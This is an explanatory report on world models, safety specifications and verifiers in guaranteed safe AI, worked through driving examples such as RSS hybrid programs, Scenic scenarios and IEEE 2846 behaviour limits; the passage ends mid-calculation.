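# World models and safety specifications: formal descriptions of an AI system's environment and of acceptable behaviour

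## Why the world and the rules are described separately

In formal AI safety research, a world model is a mathematical description of what can happen next, given the current state of an AI system's surroundings and the action the system takes. A safety specification is a mathematical statement that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, or grades behaviour between the two. With both, engineers can ask how well the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, and this question has a definite answer. A verifier is a procedure that computes or bounds that answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for research programmes that seek quantitative safety guarantees from these three parts.

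Driving is a good example for learning how the parts fit together, because a few numbers can describe a simple traffic situation and everyone knows what a crash is.

### Two driving scenes

In one scene, an AI system drives a car, the ego car, behind another along a single straight lane. The lead car may brake at any moment. In the other scene, the ego car approaches a pedestrian crossing where a parked van hides part of the pavement, and someone may step out from behind the van. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) analyses scenes similar to both. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

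The agent is the software that drives the ego car. The environment is everything else that affects the result: the road surface, the lead car, the van, the pedestrian, and usually the ego car's own brakes and tyres, because the software can command braking without controlling how well the tyres grip. The state is the set of facts that the model tracks. When the ego car is following the lead car, the gap between them and their speeds may be enough. An action is one command from the agent, such as an acceleration or a braking rate, and the agent may choose a new one ten times a second.

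An observation is what the sensors deliver, and it can leave out parts of the state. At the crossing, a child behind the van is part of the state even if no camera image shows any sign of the child yet. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on its past observations and actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as from the first sight of the van until the car has stopped or passed.

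### Rules on outputs and rules on outcomes

An engineer can check the rule "do not command more than 3 metres per second squared of acceleration" by reading the software, or enforce it with one line of code that clips every command. Neither requires any knowledge of roads. The rule "do not hit anyone" cannot be checked from the command alone, because the same gentle braking is harmless if the crossing is empty and perhaps fatal if a child steps out. Most of what people care about concerns how a system's inputs relate to outcomes like these. Without a world model, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, one can verify only specifications about the relation between inputs and outputs.

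Output rules are poor substitutes for outcome rules. A car can obey any limit on acceleration and still drive through the crossing at a constant 50 kilometres an hour. A limit on braking, which passengers might find more comfortable, can cause the collision that the outcome rule forbids.

Another advantage of outcome rules is that engineers can write them without defining correct behaviour for each learned component. It is hard to state mathematically, for example, what the car's software must do to distinguish humans from other objects in a camera image. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example by requiring a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving. However, whether the car keeps that distance depends on everything around it, so engineers must put the effort they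 save on the rule into modelling the environment. Seshia and colleagues list environment modelling first among their five challenges, and doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic.

### The four-part definition

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states the scheme formally. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of world states and O the set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over a set X, and 𝒫(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies and M is the set of all world models.

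| Part | Formal type |
|---|---|
| Policy π | (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) |
| World model m | S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)) |
| Safety specification ψ | Π × M → [0, 1] |
| Verifier V | Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]) |

The policy takes a history, meaning every observation and action up to and including the latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action. The star means that a history can be any length. Histories matter at the crossing because a pedestrian who walked behind the van two seconds ago appears in earlier images but not in the current one. A policy can also be deterministic, giving probability 1 to a single action for each history.

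The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, called a credal set. It returns a set because a modeller may know that lead cars sometimes brake hard without knowing how often. If the set has only one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. Unlike the policy, the world model receives no history, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. For example, the model can represent the ego car's brakes fading on a long descent only if the state includes brake temperature. The definition also does not specify where a trajectory starts, so an engineer has to add an initial state or a range of them.

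The specification takes a policy and a model and returns a number from 0 to 1. One such function returns the probability that the journey contains no collision. Another returns 1 if no possible trajectory contains a collision and 0 otherwise. If the model offers several distributions, the specification must also determine which one to use, and the cautious choice is the one that gives the lowest score. The score is capped at 1 because Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing from optimizing further.

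The verifier takes the same two inputs and tries to compute that number. Often it can only narrow the number down to a set of values, such as everything between 0.9999 and 1, and it may keep refining the answer for as long as it runs. A system qualifies as guaranteed safe when the verifier's answer lies within a permissible set. According to the paper, people would ideally choose these risk criteria through collective deliberation.

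The formal definition does not require the world model m to resemble the real world, so a model in which every car stops instantly would satisfy it. That requirement appears only in the paper's informal definition, which says that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

In current AI writing, "world model" is also used more loosely, usually for a neural network that has learned to generate plausible continuations of a scene. This report calls such a network a learned simulator. It produces only samples of what might happen, so a proof needs a world model in the formal sense, which defines the full range of what can happen.

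Describing the world and the rules separately is an old idea, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim it as new. They suggest that the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, was arguably the first system with separate components for modelling the world, specifying a goal and verifying a solution. The practice of proving that a program satisfies a stated property comes from program verification. If the program interacts with an environment, the verification task also includes a description of that environment, which Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains is there to make the assumptions about it explicit. The closed loop, in which a controller acts on a physical system and receives the response through sensors, comes from control theory. In classical verification, the verifier returns yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with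 a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. Under the 2024 definition, the verifier returns a number instead.

### Changing one part at a time

An example with invented numbers shows what the separation does. An ego car follows a lead car with a 30-metre gap between their bumpers, and both travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The ego car's policy is to hold its speed until one second after the lead car starts braking, then brake at 6 metres per second squared until it stops. The world model allows the lead car to brake to a standstill at any constant rate up to 6 metres per second squared. The specification is that no possible trajectory contains a collision.

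A car that brakes at rate a from speed v stops after v²/2a metres. In the worst case, the lead car therefore stops after 33.3 metres. The ego car covers 20 metres before it reacts and another 33.3 while braking. It stops 10 metres behind the lead car, so the value of the specification is 1.

If only the model changes, so that the lead car can brake at up to 9 m/s², the lead car can stop in 22.2 metres while the ego car still needs 53.3. The difference of 31.1 metres exceeds the 30-metre gap, so the value drops to 0, even though the ego car and the specification are unchanged. The value is also 0 if the first model is kept and only the specification changes, to require a gap of at least 15 metres at all times. In that case, the possible trajectories are the same as before.

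*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), which uses an automatic emergency braking system as its example, defines the validity domain of a specification as the set of environment behaviours under which a given system satisfies it. For the car above, the validity domain of "no collision" includes every lead-car braking rate up to about 8.6 metres per second squared, while for the 15-metre rule it ends at about 5.2. Verification means checking that every environment behaviour the world model allows is inside the validity domain.

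Writing the world model and the safety specification separately has a practical benefit, because questions about each are settled differently. Measurement can show whether cars on a given road can brake at 9 metres per second squared, but a regulator or the public has to decide whether 15 metres is a proper margin. A rule of thumb such as "stay 30 metres back" combines the two, so someone who disagrees with it cannot tell whether to dispute the braking assumption or the margin. Separate descriptions also let investigators ask, after a crash, whether the model left out something that happened or the specification permitted something it should not have.

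The world model still depends partly on the specification, because it needs enough detail to evaluate the rules. For example, a rule about pedestrians cannot be evaluated in a model whose states contain only cars.

### What mileage can and cannot show

The obvious alternative to a formal model is to drive the car a great deal and count the accidents, which doesn't require anyone to write down a description of the road. In the simplest version, which Dalrymple and colleagues give, a car that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles in the same conditions.

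Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a short lemma that counts against relying on an accident-free record. Suppose a car has an accident in any given hour with probability p, where p is below 0.1, and that the hours are independent. The probability of no accident in 1/p hours is (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p. Because 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) for x between 0 and 0.1, that probability is at least e^(−2), or about 13.5%. The bound is loose, and the exact value is between 35% and 37%. So a car that crashes once in a million hours on average has better than a one-in-three chance of completing a million hours without a crash, the same record as a car that never crashes. The "probably" in the million-mile example is therefore a large qualification. Reducing the chance of such a false pass to 5% takes about three times as much driving.

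The problem is that 1/p is very large. The Mobileye paper puts human driving at about one death per million hours and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death in 10⁹ hours. Aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags inspired this target. At about 30 miles an hour, 10⁹ hours is roughly thirty billion miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, had similarly concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

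Other road users react to how a car drives, so a new version of its planning software meets different situations from the old one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, for validation purposes, changing a single line of code creates a new system, and the test driving has to start again. They largely exempt sensing software, because what a camera sees depends much less on the car's decisions and engineers can test the software on recorded data.

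Fleets have grown considerably since 2017. The robotaxi operator Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is 0.9% of thirty billion. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo gave in an earlier update, the full distance would take about 144 years. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, or about three crashes where about 58 would have been expected. A few hundred million miles are therefore enough to detect harms this common. The result holds for the places where the cars drive, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that these are exclusively pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo presents the figures as retrospective validation and judges readiness by a separate safety case.

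How worrying the thirty-billion-mile figure is depends on its assumptions, most of all the safety target. If society accepted parity with human drivers, the same calculation would require thirty million miles, and Waymo's fleet has driven nine times that. The lemma also treats every hour as an independent draw from an unchanging world, which overstates how much mileage can show. If people start driving more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, the miles driven before that change no longer represent current road conditions.

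Other assumptions are strict. The calculation uses only the accident count and ignores near misses, engineering analysis and everything else known about the car. A reliability researcher objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence one already had. The researcher also defended the bare calculation in the same message as a check on overoptimistic claims, which seems the right use for it. The rule that every change restarts the count is also strict. A fix to the navigation display surely does not erase the evidence about braking, but to argue that a change is harmless, an engineer has to reason about how the car's behaviour affects the road, which already requires a model of some kind.

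Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that simulation can replace miles of test driving. A simulator may predict one policy's accident rate almost perfectly but fail on a new policy that, with probability 10⁻⁸, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, because the simulator has never had to represent that confusion. The objection applies equally to formal world models. A proof covers every trajectory the model allows, and engineers can rerun it after a software change without more test driving, but it is not evidence that the model is right.

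Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound on how much model errors can weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. With an error probability of one in a billion per step, the bound guarantees only that the hourly risk stays below about 3.6 in 100,000, which is 36,000 times the Mobileye target. The bound is pessimistic, since most modelling errors do not end in a crash, but guaranteeing the target would still need either an extraordinarily accurate model or one that deliberately allows for more behaviour than will ever occur.

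## Describing the car, the road and other road users as a mathematical model

The car-following scene is small enough to model by hand, and it already involves most of the choices that modellers face in larger scenes.

### From a traffic scene to equations

Both cars stay in one lane, so a single number, the distance along the lane from a fixed starting point, is enough to give each car's position. Let x₁ be the position of the ego car's front bumper and x₂ that of the lead car's rear bumper. The gap is then x₂ − x₁. What can happen next also depends on speed, since a 10-metre gap that is comfortable at walking pace is dangerous at motorway speed. The state therefore includes both positions and the two speeds, v₁ and v₂.

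To check whether a state is complete, a modeller can ask whether two situations with the same state could develop differently after the same command. They could if the command is a brake-pedal position and the state omits brake pressure, because brakes take a moment to build up pressure. A car that is already braking therefore slows sooner than one whose pedal has only just moved. The modeller can add brake pressure to the state, or treat acceleration as the command and account for the delay with a longer reaction time.

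With the simpler option, the ego car's action is its acceleration a₁, which is negative when the car brakes. The agent does not control the lead car's acceleration a₂, so the model has to specify its possible values, for example anything from −6 to 3 metres per second squared.

Each car's position x, speed v and acceleration a are related by x′ = v and v′ = a, where the prime means "rate of change". If the acceleration stays constant for t seconds, the new position is x + vt + ½at² and the new speed is v + at. The model must also keep speeds from falling below zero, because otherwise a braking car would stop and then reverse. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second with a 30-metre gap, and the lead car starts braking at 6 metres per second squared while the ego car holds its speed. A tenth of a second later, the lead car has covered 1.97 metres and the ego car 2 metres, so the gap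 is 29.97 metres. After a full second, the gap is 27 metres and the lead car has slowed to 14 metres per second.

Finally, the model must include starting conditions. A single starting point describes only one situation, so a proof usually covers a range of them, such as every pair of speeds with a large enough gap between the cars. The range must exclude starts from which no policy can prevent a crash, such as the cars being one metre apart with the ego car going 20 metres per second faster.

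### Closing the loop

So far a₁ is an open input. Adding a policy closes the loop. The policy reads an observation and sets a₁, the equations update the state of both cars, and the new state produces the next observation. Only the closed loop has a definite set of trajectories, so the question of whether the cars can collide has an answer only once a policy is specified.

The closed loop, which combines the policy with the road, can need more state variables than the road alone. In the earlier worked example, the policy keeps the following car's speed constant until one second after the lead car starts braking. Predicting what the following car will do therefore requires knowing how long the lead car has been braking, so the combined state includes a clock as well as the positions and speeds.

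The ego car can also influence other road users. In a model of the pedestrian crossing, a person might step out when the car comes within 15 metres. If a policy makes the car approach more slowly, the person steps out later and the car needs less distance to stop. A recording of real traffic cannot represent this influence, because the recorded pedestrian steps out at the same moment whatever the new policy does.

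### Finite states, probabilities and hidden facts

A finite transition system is the simplest kind of model. It consists of a finite set of states, some marked as starting states, and a list of which states can follow which. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) use this form for motorway driving in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*. They divide the road into a grid of cells, and a state records which cell each car occupies. In their car-following scene, the lead car either stays in its cell or moves forward one cell at each step. The ego car moves forward unless the lead car is in the cell ahead.

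The model lists the lead car's possible moves, including staying put, without giving their probabilities. This is called nondeterminism, and a guarantee must then hold for every listed case. Because the number of states is finite, a computer can search all trajectories up to a given length, but there can be very many. Two cars in a lane of ten cells have 100 possible arrangements, so there are 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences of five arrangements. If each car can only stay or advance one cell, at most 100 × 4⁴ = 25,600 of those sequences remain. Tulcan and colleagues built a checker that uses such limits on motion. Their brute-force version reached a ten-minute time limit on larger versions of the car-following, crossing, overtaking and platooning scenes.

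A Markov decision process assigns a probability to each possible next state instead of only listing them. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For example, the lead driver might brake hard with probability 1 in 1,000 in each tenth of a second, which makes hard braking about 45% likely within a minute. Once a policy determines the actions, every event in the model has a probability, including a collision. The modeller now has to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000, which is assumed to be the same at every moment. Drivers brake more often when they approach a red light, so a better model would include the light in the state.

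*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a world model as a model that returns a set of probability distributions. Markov decision processes and transition systems both fit this definition. For a Markov decision process, the set contains one distribution. For a transition system, it contains one distribution for each possible next state, and that distribution gives the state probability 1.

A policy for an ordinary Markov decision process may use the whole state. At the crossing, that would let the car react to someone hidden behind the van. A partially observed Markov decision process prevents this by giving the policy only observations, and it specifies the probability of each observation in each state. The simulator in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) works this way. It places parked cars at random on both sides of a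 street and calculates from the geometry which objects the ego car's sensors can detect. The simulated pedestrians are points that reach walking speed instantly. Their speeds come from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 metres per second. The full curve gives a negative speed about 0.6% of the time, so a modeller who uses it should cut off the lower end.

The policy can use its observations to calculate a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone is standing behind the van, equally likely in the near half or the far half of the hidden area. The car moves forward until its camera can see one half, and nobody is there. The chance that someone is in the other half is now 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. If the van had still hidden the whole area, an image showing no one would have left the chance at 2%.

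### The two-car scene as a hybrid program

The driving software makes decisions at separate moments, but the car moves continuously between them. A model that checks for contact only every tenth of a second can miss a collision that begins and ends between two checks. A hybrid system avoids this by modelling both the discrete decisions and the continuous motion between them. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) write the RSS rules for two cars as a hybrid program, which describes the controller and the physics together.

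With shorter names for the constants, the program for two cars travelling in the same direction is:

```
1  ( (  ?(x2 − x1 ≥ D);
2       a1 := *; ?(−B ≤ a1 ≤ A);  a2 := *; ?(−B ≤ a2 ≤ A)
3     ∪
4       ?(x2 − x1 ≤ D);
5       ( a1 := *; ?(a1 ≤ −b)  ∪  ?(v1 = 0); a1 := 0 );
6       ( a2 := *; ?(a2 ≥ −B)  ∪  ?(v2 = 0); a2 := 0 )  );
7     t := 0;
8     { x1′ = v1, v1′ = a1, x2′ = v2, v2′ = a2, t′ = 1
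          &  t ≤ ρ, v1 ≥ 0, v2 ≥ 0 }
9  )*
```

D is the safe distance that RSS prescribes for the current speeds. A is the maximum acceleration, B the hardest possible braking, b the minimum braking (weaker than B) that the ego car must achieve in an emergency, and ρ the reaction time.

Line 1 tests whether the gap is at least the safe distance. A question mark means that the run continues only if the condition holds. In line 2, `a1 := *` gives the ego car's acceleration an arbitrary value, and the test after it discards values outside the permitted range. The model sets the lead car's acceleration in the same way. So when the gap is safe, both cars may do anything from full braking to full acceleration.

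The symbol ∪ in line 3 is a nondeterministic choice between two branches. The second branch starts in line 4 and applies when the gap is no larger than the safe distance D. If the gap equals D, either branch can be taken. Line 5 requires the ego car to brake at b or harder, or to stay still if it has already stopped. Without the option to stay still, a stopped car would have to keep decelerating, which would make its speed negative. Line 8 forbids negative speed, so time in the model could not advance. Line 6 lets the lead car do anything except brake harder than B, and it too can remain stopped.

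Line 7 resets a clock. In line 8, the cars move according to the equations for any length of time up to ρ, after which the controller must choose again. Since the motion may end at any point within that limit, the program can reach every state along the way, so a collision between two checks cannot be missed. The star in line 9 repeats everything any number of times.

The safety claim has the form "starting conditions → [program] x₁ ≤ x₂". The starting conditions include a gap of at least D, and the square brackets mean that x₁ ≤ x₂ holds in every state the program can reach. Strauss and Mitsch proved the claim with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

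The program uses arbitrary values for the lead car because the modeller cannot know what it will do, and for the ego car because the designer has not yet chosen a specific policy. The same proof covers a cautious policy and a sporty one, provided all their choices satisfy lines 1 to 5. The program therefore contains a rule for the controller as well as a world model. The world model alone would keep the lead car's choices and the motion, and leave a₁ as an input.

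Small mistakes in such a program can greatly change the behaviour it describes. The main text of *Slow Down, Move Over* omits the minus sign from the bound in line 6, printing it as a₂ ≥ B, although the appendix describes the intended limit on braking. Read literally, the printed version makes a moving lead car accelerate hard whenever the ego car gets too close. A proof about that program could be valid without covering a lead car that keeps braking.

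### Choosing what the state contains

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) express 19 driving objectives as formulas in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving systems. Each formula is meaningful only if the state contains certain facts.

| Rule or score in *ScenicRules* | What the state has to contain |
|---|---|
| No collision with a vulnerable road user | The outlines and positions of the ego car and of every pedestrian and cyclist |
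| Severity of such a collision | Masses and speeds as well, because the score uses changes in kinetic energy |
| Staying within the drivable area | The ego car's outline and a map of the area |
| Distance from pedestrians beside the road | The pedestrians' positions and the edge of the road |

The first rule requires that the ego car never overlap with a vulnerable road user. In symbols, p₀(t) ∩ pⱼ(t) = ∅ at every time t and for every j in V, where V is the set of vulnerable road users, p₀(t) is the area the ego car covers at time t, and pⱼ(t) is the area person j covers.

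If a modeller drops pedestrians and cyclists from the state, the rule cannot be stated because V and pⱼ no longer refer to anything. But if the software keeps V as an empty list, the formula is true in every run, because a statement about every member of an empty set is always true. The car then gets a perfect score for avoiding pedestrians, which hides their absence from the model.

A less drastic simplification records pedestrians, cyclists and litter bins all as "objects". The stricter rule "hit no object" can then replace the rule about people. However, if a collision is unavoidable, the model cannot represent hitting the bin as better than hitting the person.

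More detailed models are harder to check. Strauss and Mitsch leave out tyre friction because including it would mean the equations of motion no longer had an exact solution that can be written as a formula, and the proof would need more advanced methods. Even with the simpler equations, the automatic procedure for the arithmetic could not finish in a reasonable time until they split the problem into smaller steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that a more abstract state can make verification more tractable and some specifications easier to express, but may make predictions less accurate.

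In the earlier example, where the lead car brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, the ego car needs a gap of 20 metres at 20 metres per second. Suppose the actual gap is 25 metres, but the model records only which 10-metre cell each car is in. The cars can then be two cells apart, which is consistent with any gap from 10 to 30 metres. A cautious verifier has to assume a gap of 10 metres and reports a possible collision, although the ego car would stop with 5 metres to spare.

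False alarms like this are undesirable but safe. A proof in a coarse model carries over to a detailed one if the coarse model allows every behaviour that the detailed model allows. Tulcan and colleagues' grid doesn't meet this condition for braking, because a car that advanced one cell in the last step can stay put in the next, and no real car stops that abruptly. They intend the grid for high-level planning, such as choosing when to change lanes, and leave precise control of the car to later stages.

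### Assembling a larger scene

For a complete driving system, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model made up of a set of scenarios. Each one includes models of:

- the car's other components, such as sensors and brakes
- the agents and objects nearby, with their attributes and behaviour
- the surroundings, including the layout of the space, the time of day and the weather
- the people involved, with their preferences and objectives

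Experts are expected to write some parts of the world model, and machine learning to supply others. If the car has a backup system, that system gets a separate world model with weaker assumptions, so that its guarantee can still hold when the main system's assumptions fail.

Lane-based coordinates help keep the equations simple on real roads. One coordinate is the distance along the lane, and the other is the car's sideways distance from a reference line, usually the centre of the lane or road. In these coordinates a bend looks like a straight line, so the two-car equations still apply. A crossing example from the Stanford research group SISL stores a car's position and heading on the map, as well as its lane, distance along the lane and sideways offset. Lane coordinates distort distances slightly. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car 2 metres outside the centre line travels 4% further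 than its lane coordinate indicates.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. In a world model, it determines the starting conditions and the ranges of the constants. An ego car that can always brake at 6 metres per second squared stops from 20 metres per second in 33 metres. On ice, where it may brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 200 metres. The two-car program does not include the road surface in its state, so "the road is dry" is an assumption outside the model. If the road freezes, the proof remains mathematically valid but may not hold for the real car. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a deployed vehicle has to keep checking whether such assumptions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues assign this task to runtime monitors,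 programs that check for broken assumptions while the car drives and switch to backup behaviour if necessary.

Writing out every scene in the operational design domain by hand would take far too long. *Scenic* (2020) describes a programming language of the same name, in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes and their agents' behaviour. In the program below, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The scene is adapted from *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models that write Scenic code.

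```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior Drive():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=10)
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 12:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)

behavior StepOut(trigger):
    speed = Range(0.9, 2.1)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(speed)

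ego = new Car with behavior Drive
kerb = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
van = new Car left of kerb by 0.5
new Pedestrian ahead of van by 1, facing 90 deg relative to van,
    with regionContainedIn None, with behavior StepOut(15)
require (distance from ego to van) > 30
```

The first two lines load a map and Scenic's library for driving. `Drive` makes the ego car follow its lane at 10 metres per second and brake fully while a pedestrian is within 12 metres. `StepOut` draws a walking speed at random, waits until the ego car is within 15 metres, then starts the pedestrian walking. In the remaining lines, Scenic picks a random position for the ego car, parks the van half a metre from a visible stretch of kerb, and puts the pedestrian just beyond the van, facing the road. The last line rejects scenes in which the car starts too close.

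In this program, `distanceToClosest` uses the true state, so the ego car brakes for a pedestrian it could not yet see. A proper model of the crossing would have to make the braking condition depend on what the sensors detect, and Scenic has a `can see` operator for visibility conditions. To test real driving software, engineers let it control the ego car in place of `Drive`.

A Scenic program contains no equations of motion. According to Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial, Scenic collects the agents' chosen actions at every time step and sends them to a simulator, which advances the scene by one step and returns the new state. The world model therefore consists of both the program and the simulator. Engineers usually draw sample runs from a detailed simulator because its physics is too complicated for a proof.

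The program also determines how much the model can vary. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic to model a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing, a scene they also tested on a track. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second, and only the starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation vary, so no run includes a pedestrian who turns back or starts running. Even with these three numbers fixed, repeated simulations differed somewhat because the driving software did not always behave identically. The software's internal timing was part of the closed loop, but the three numbers did not capture it.

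Engineers can combine small scenarios into larger ones. An example in Scenic's *Composing Scenarios* guide adds a pedestrian to a two-lane road. If the scenario runs on its own, it creates an ego car on such a road. If it is part of a larger scenario, it uses the existing ego car and first requires that car to be on a two-lane road. Without this check, the scenario could run on a road where its assumptions are false.

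## Representing uncertainty about people, sensors and probabilities

The models of the two driving scenes handle unknowns differently. The Scenic program draws the pedestrian's walking speed at random from a range, which gives every speed a definite probability. The hybrid program lets the lead car brake at any rate up to a limit and assigns no probabilities to those rates. Whether a model assigns probabilities determines what kind of guarantee a verifier can produce.

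### What each representation can guarantee

If the model contains a single probability distribution, the verifier can calculate a risk, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision on a given journey. Engineers can use this figure to compare policies or add up the risk for a whole fleet. But the figure is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, so a single distribution works best for things that engineers can measure many times under the same conditions, such as the random error of a distance sensor.

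With nondeterminism, the guarantee is that no listed behaviour leads to a collision, however often lead cars brake hard. But the verifier cannot grade risks. If a crash is possible under two policies, both fail, even if one is a thousand times more dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability can express, and Knightian uncertainty, where there is no good basis for choosing a probability. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can represent both. For example, a modeller might put the chance that the lead car brakes hard in the next minute somewhere between 1% and 5%. The verifier then calculates the collision risk for the worst distribution in the set. If the real distribution is in the set, the real risk is no higher than that.

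Assumptions about how sensor failures are related can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give this calculation for redundant components in general. But heavy rain might make both sensors fail at once. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance of a double miss could be anything from 0 to 1 in 1,000, because a double miss cannot be more common than a miss by the camera alone. A verifier that allows for all these cases has to use 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the risk if failures are independent. Engineers can narrow the range by recording how often the sensors fail together.

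### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance, and checking that the specification holds for all of them.

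How often people step into the road depends on the street and the time of day, and may change once they get used to automated cars. A guarantee that covers a set of behaviours still holds when these frequencies change, as long as nobody does anything outside the set.

Someone has to decide what belongs in the set. The engineering standards body IEEE (2022) says drivers and automated cars should consider what is "reasonably foreseeable". It questions whether human drivers really prepare for the hardest braking theoretically possible, or for a pedestrian who might leap sideways into the road at any moment. IEEE defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but gives no minimum rate, so people can still disagree about whether to include rare behaviour.

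IEEE's working group published the resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022. For each traffic scenario it covers, the standard lists the quantities for which developers must assume a limit. When the ego car follows another vehicle, the only such quantity is how hard that vehicle can brake. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the quantities include walking speed, how quickly the person can change direction and how long they take to respond. The standard also covers people and vehicles that the ego car cannot yet see, as in the scene with the van.

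The standard names these limits but leaves their values to developers. Regulators had set few values by January 2022. IEEE's overview cites a German regulation under which a car may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. IEEE 3321-2024, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), later gave guidance on choosing values, validating them and updating them as a situation develops. IEEE has also approved 2846a-2025, an amendment to the original standard with almost the same stated scope. Both versions exclude perception and prediction errors, so developers who follow either one still need a separate model of the sensors.

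### Taking the limits from recorded traffic

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derives values for IEEE 2846 from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A script treated each car in turn as the ego car, found every occurrence of four scenarios and recorded how the other road users moved. The largest value in each scenario became the limit.

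The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead, in 328 cases, was 2.01 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the German figure. The ego car in the earlier example reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it needs a gap of only about 1.5 metres if no lead car ever brakes harder than the campus limit of 2.01, but 33 metres if the lead car can brake at 10. A proof that uses the campus limit could therefore approve tailgating at 72 kilometres an hour, and its guarantee would not cover an ordinary emergency stop by the car ahead.

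If future cases resemble the recorded ones, a limit set at the largest of 328 recorded values has a 1 in 329 chance of being exceeded in the next case. That is far too high for something that happens on every drive. The limit for pedestrians walking ahead of the car in its lane came from only three cases, so the chance is 1 in 4. Certad and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may not be representative. More video would improve the limits, but mostly for conditions like those on the campus, where the speed limit was 50 kilometres an hour.

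Limits can also be too wide. The research listed in IEEE's overview includes an average walking speed of 1.5 metres per second at one type of crossing and a maximum running speed of 12.4, roughly an Olympic sprinter's. Suppose someone stands 2 metres from the path of an ego car with the same reaction time and brakes as before. At 1.5 metres per second, the person reaches the path in 1.33 seconds, and a car travelling at up to 4 metres per second (14 kilometres an hour) can always either stop in time or get its front past the person first. At 12.4 metres per second, the person reaches the path in 0.16 seconds, so no speed is safe and the car could never pass anyone on the pavement.

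IEEE 2846 is meant to make cars safer without "unnecessarily constraining" how they drive, but neither limit in this example does both. The wide limit stops the car, and the narrow one is an average, so it leaves out roughly half of all pedestrians. Assigning even very rough probabilities to rare behaviour is one way to achieve both aims.

### The crossing calculation

Suppose a model divides the ego car's journey past the van into equal time steps. In each step, someone walks out with probability p, and the modeller knows only that p is between 0.001 and 0.01. The model allows at most one person to walk out. Passing at speed takes 3 steps, and the car has a 0.5 probability of hitting someone who walks out. Passing slowly takes 6 steps but lowers that probability to 0.02.

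The chance that nobody steps out in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. If c is the chance of a collision once someone has stepped out, the total collision risk is c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). For the fast policy with p = 0.001, that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999³), or about 0.0015.

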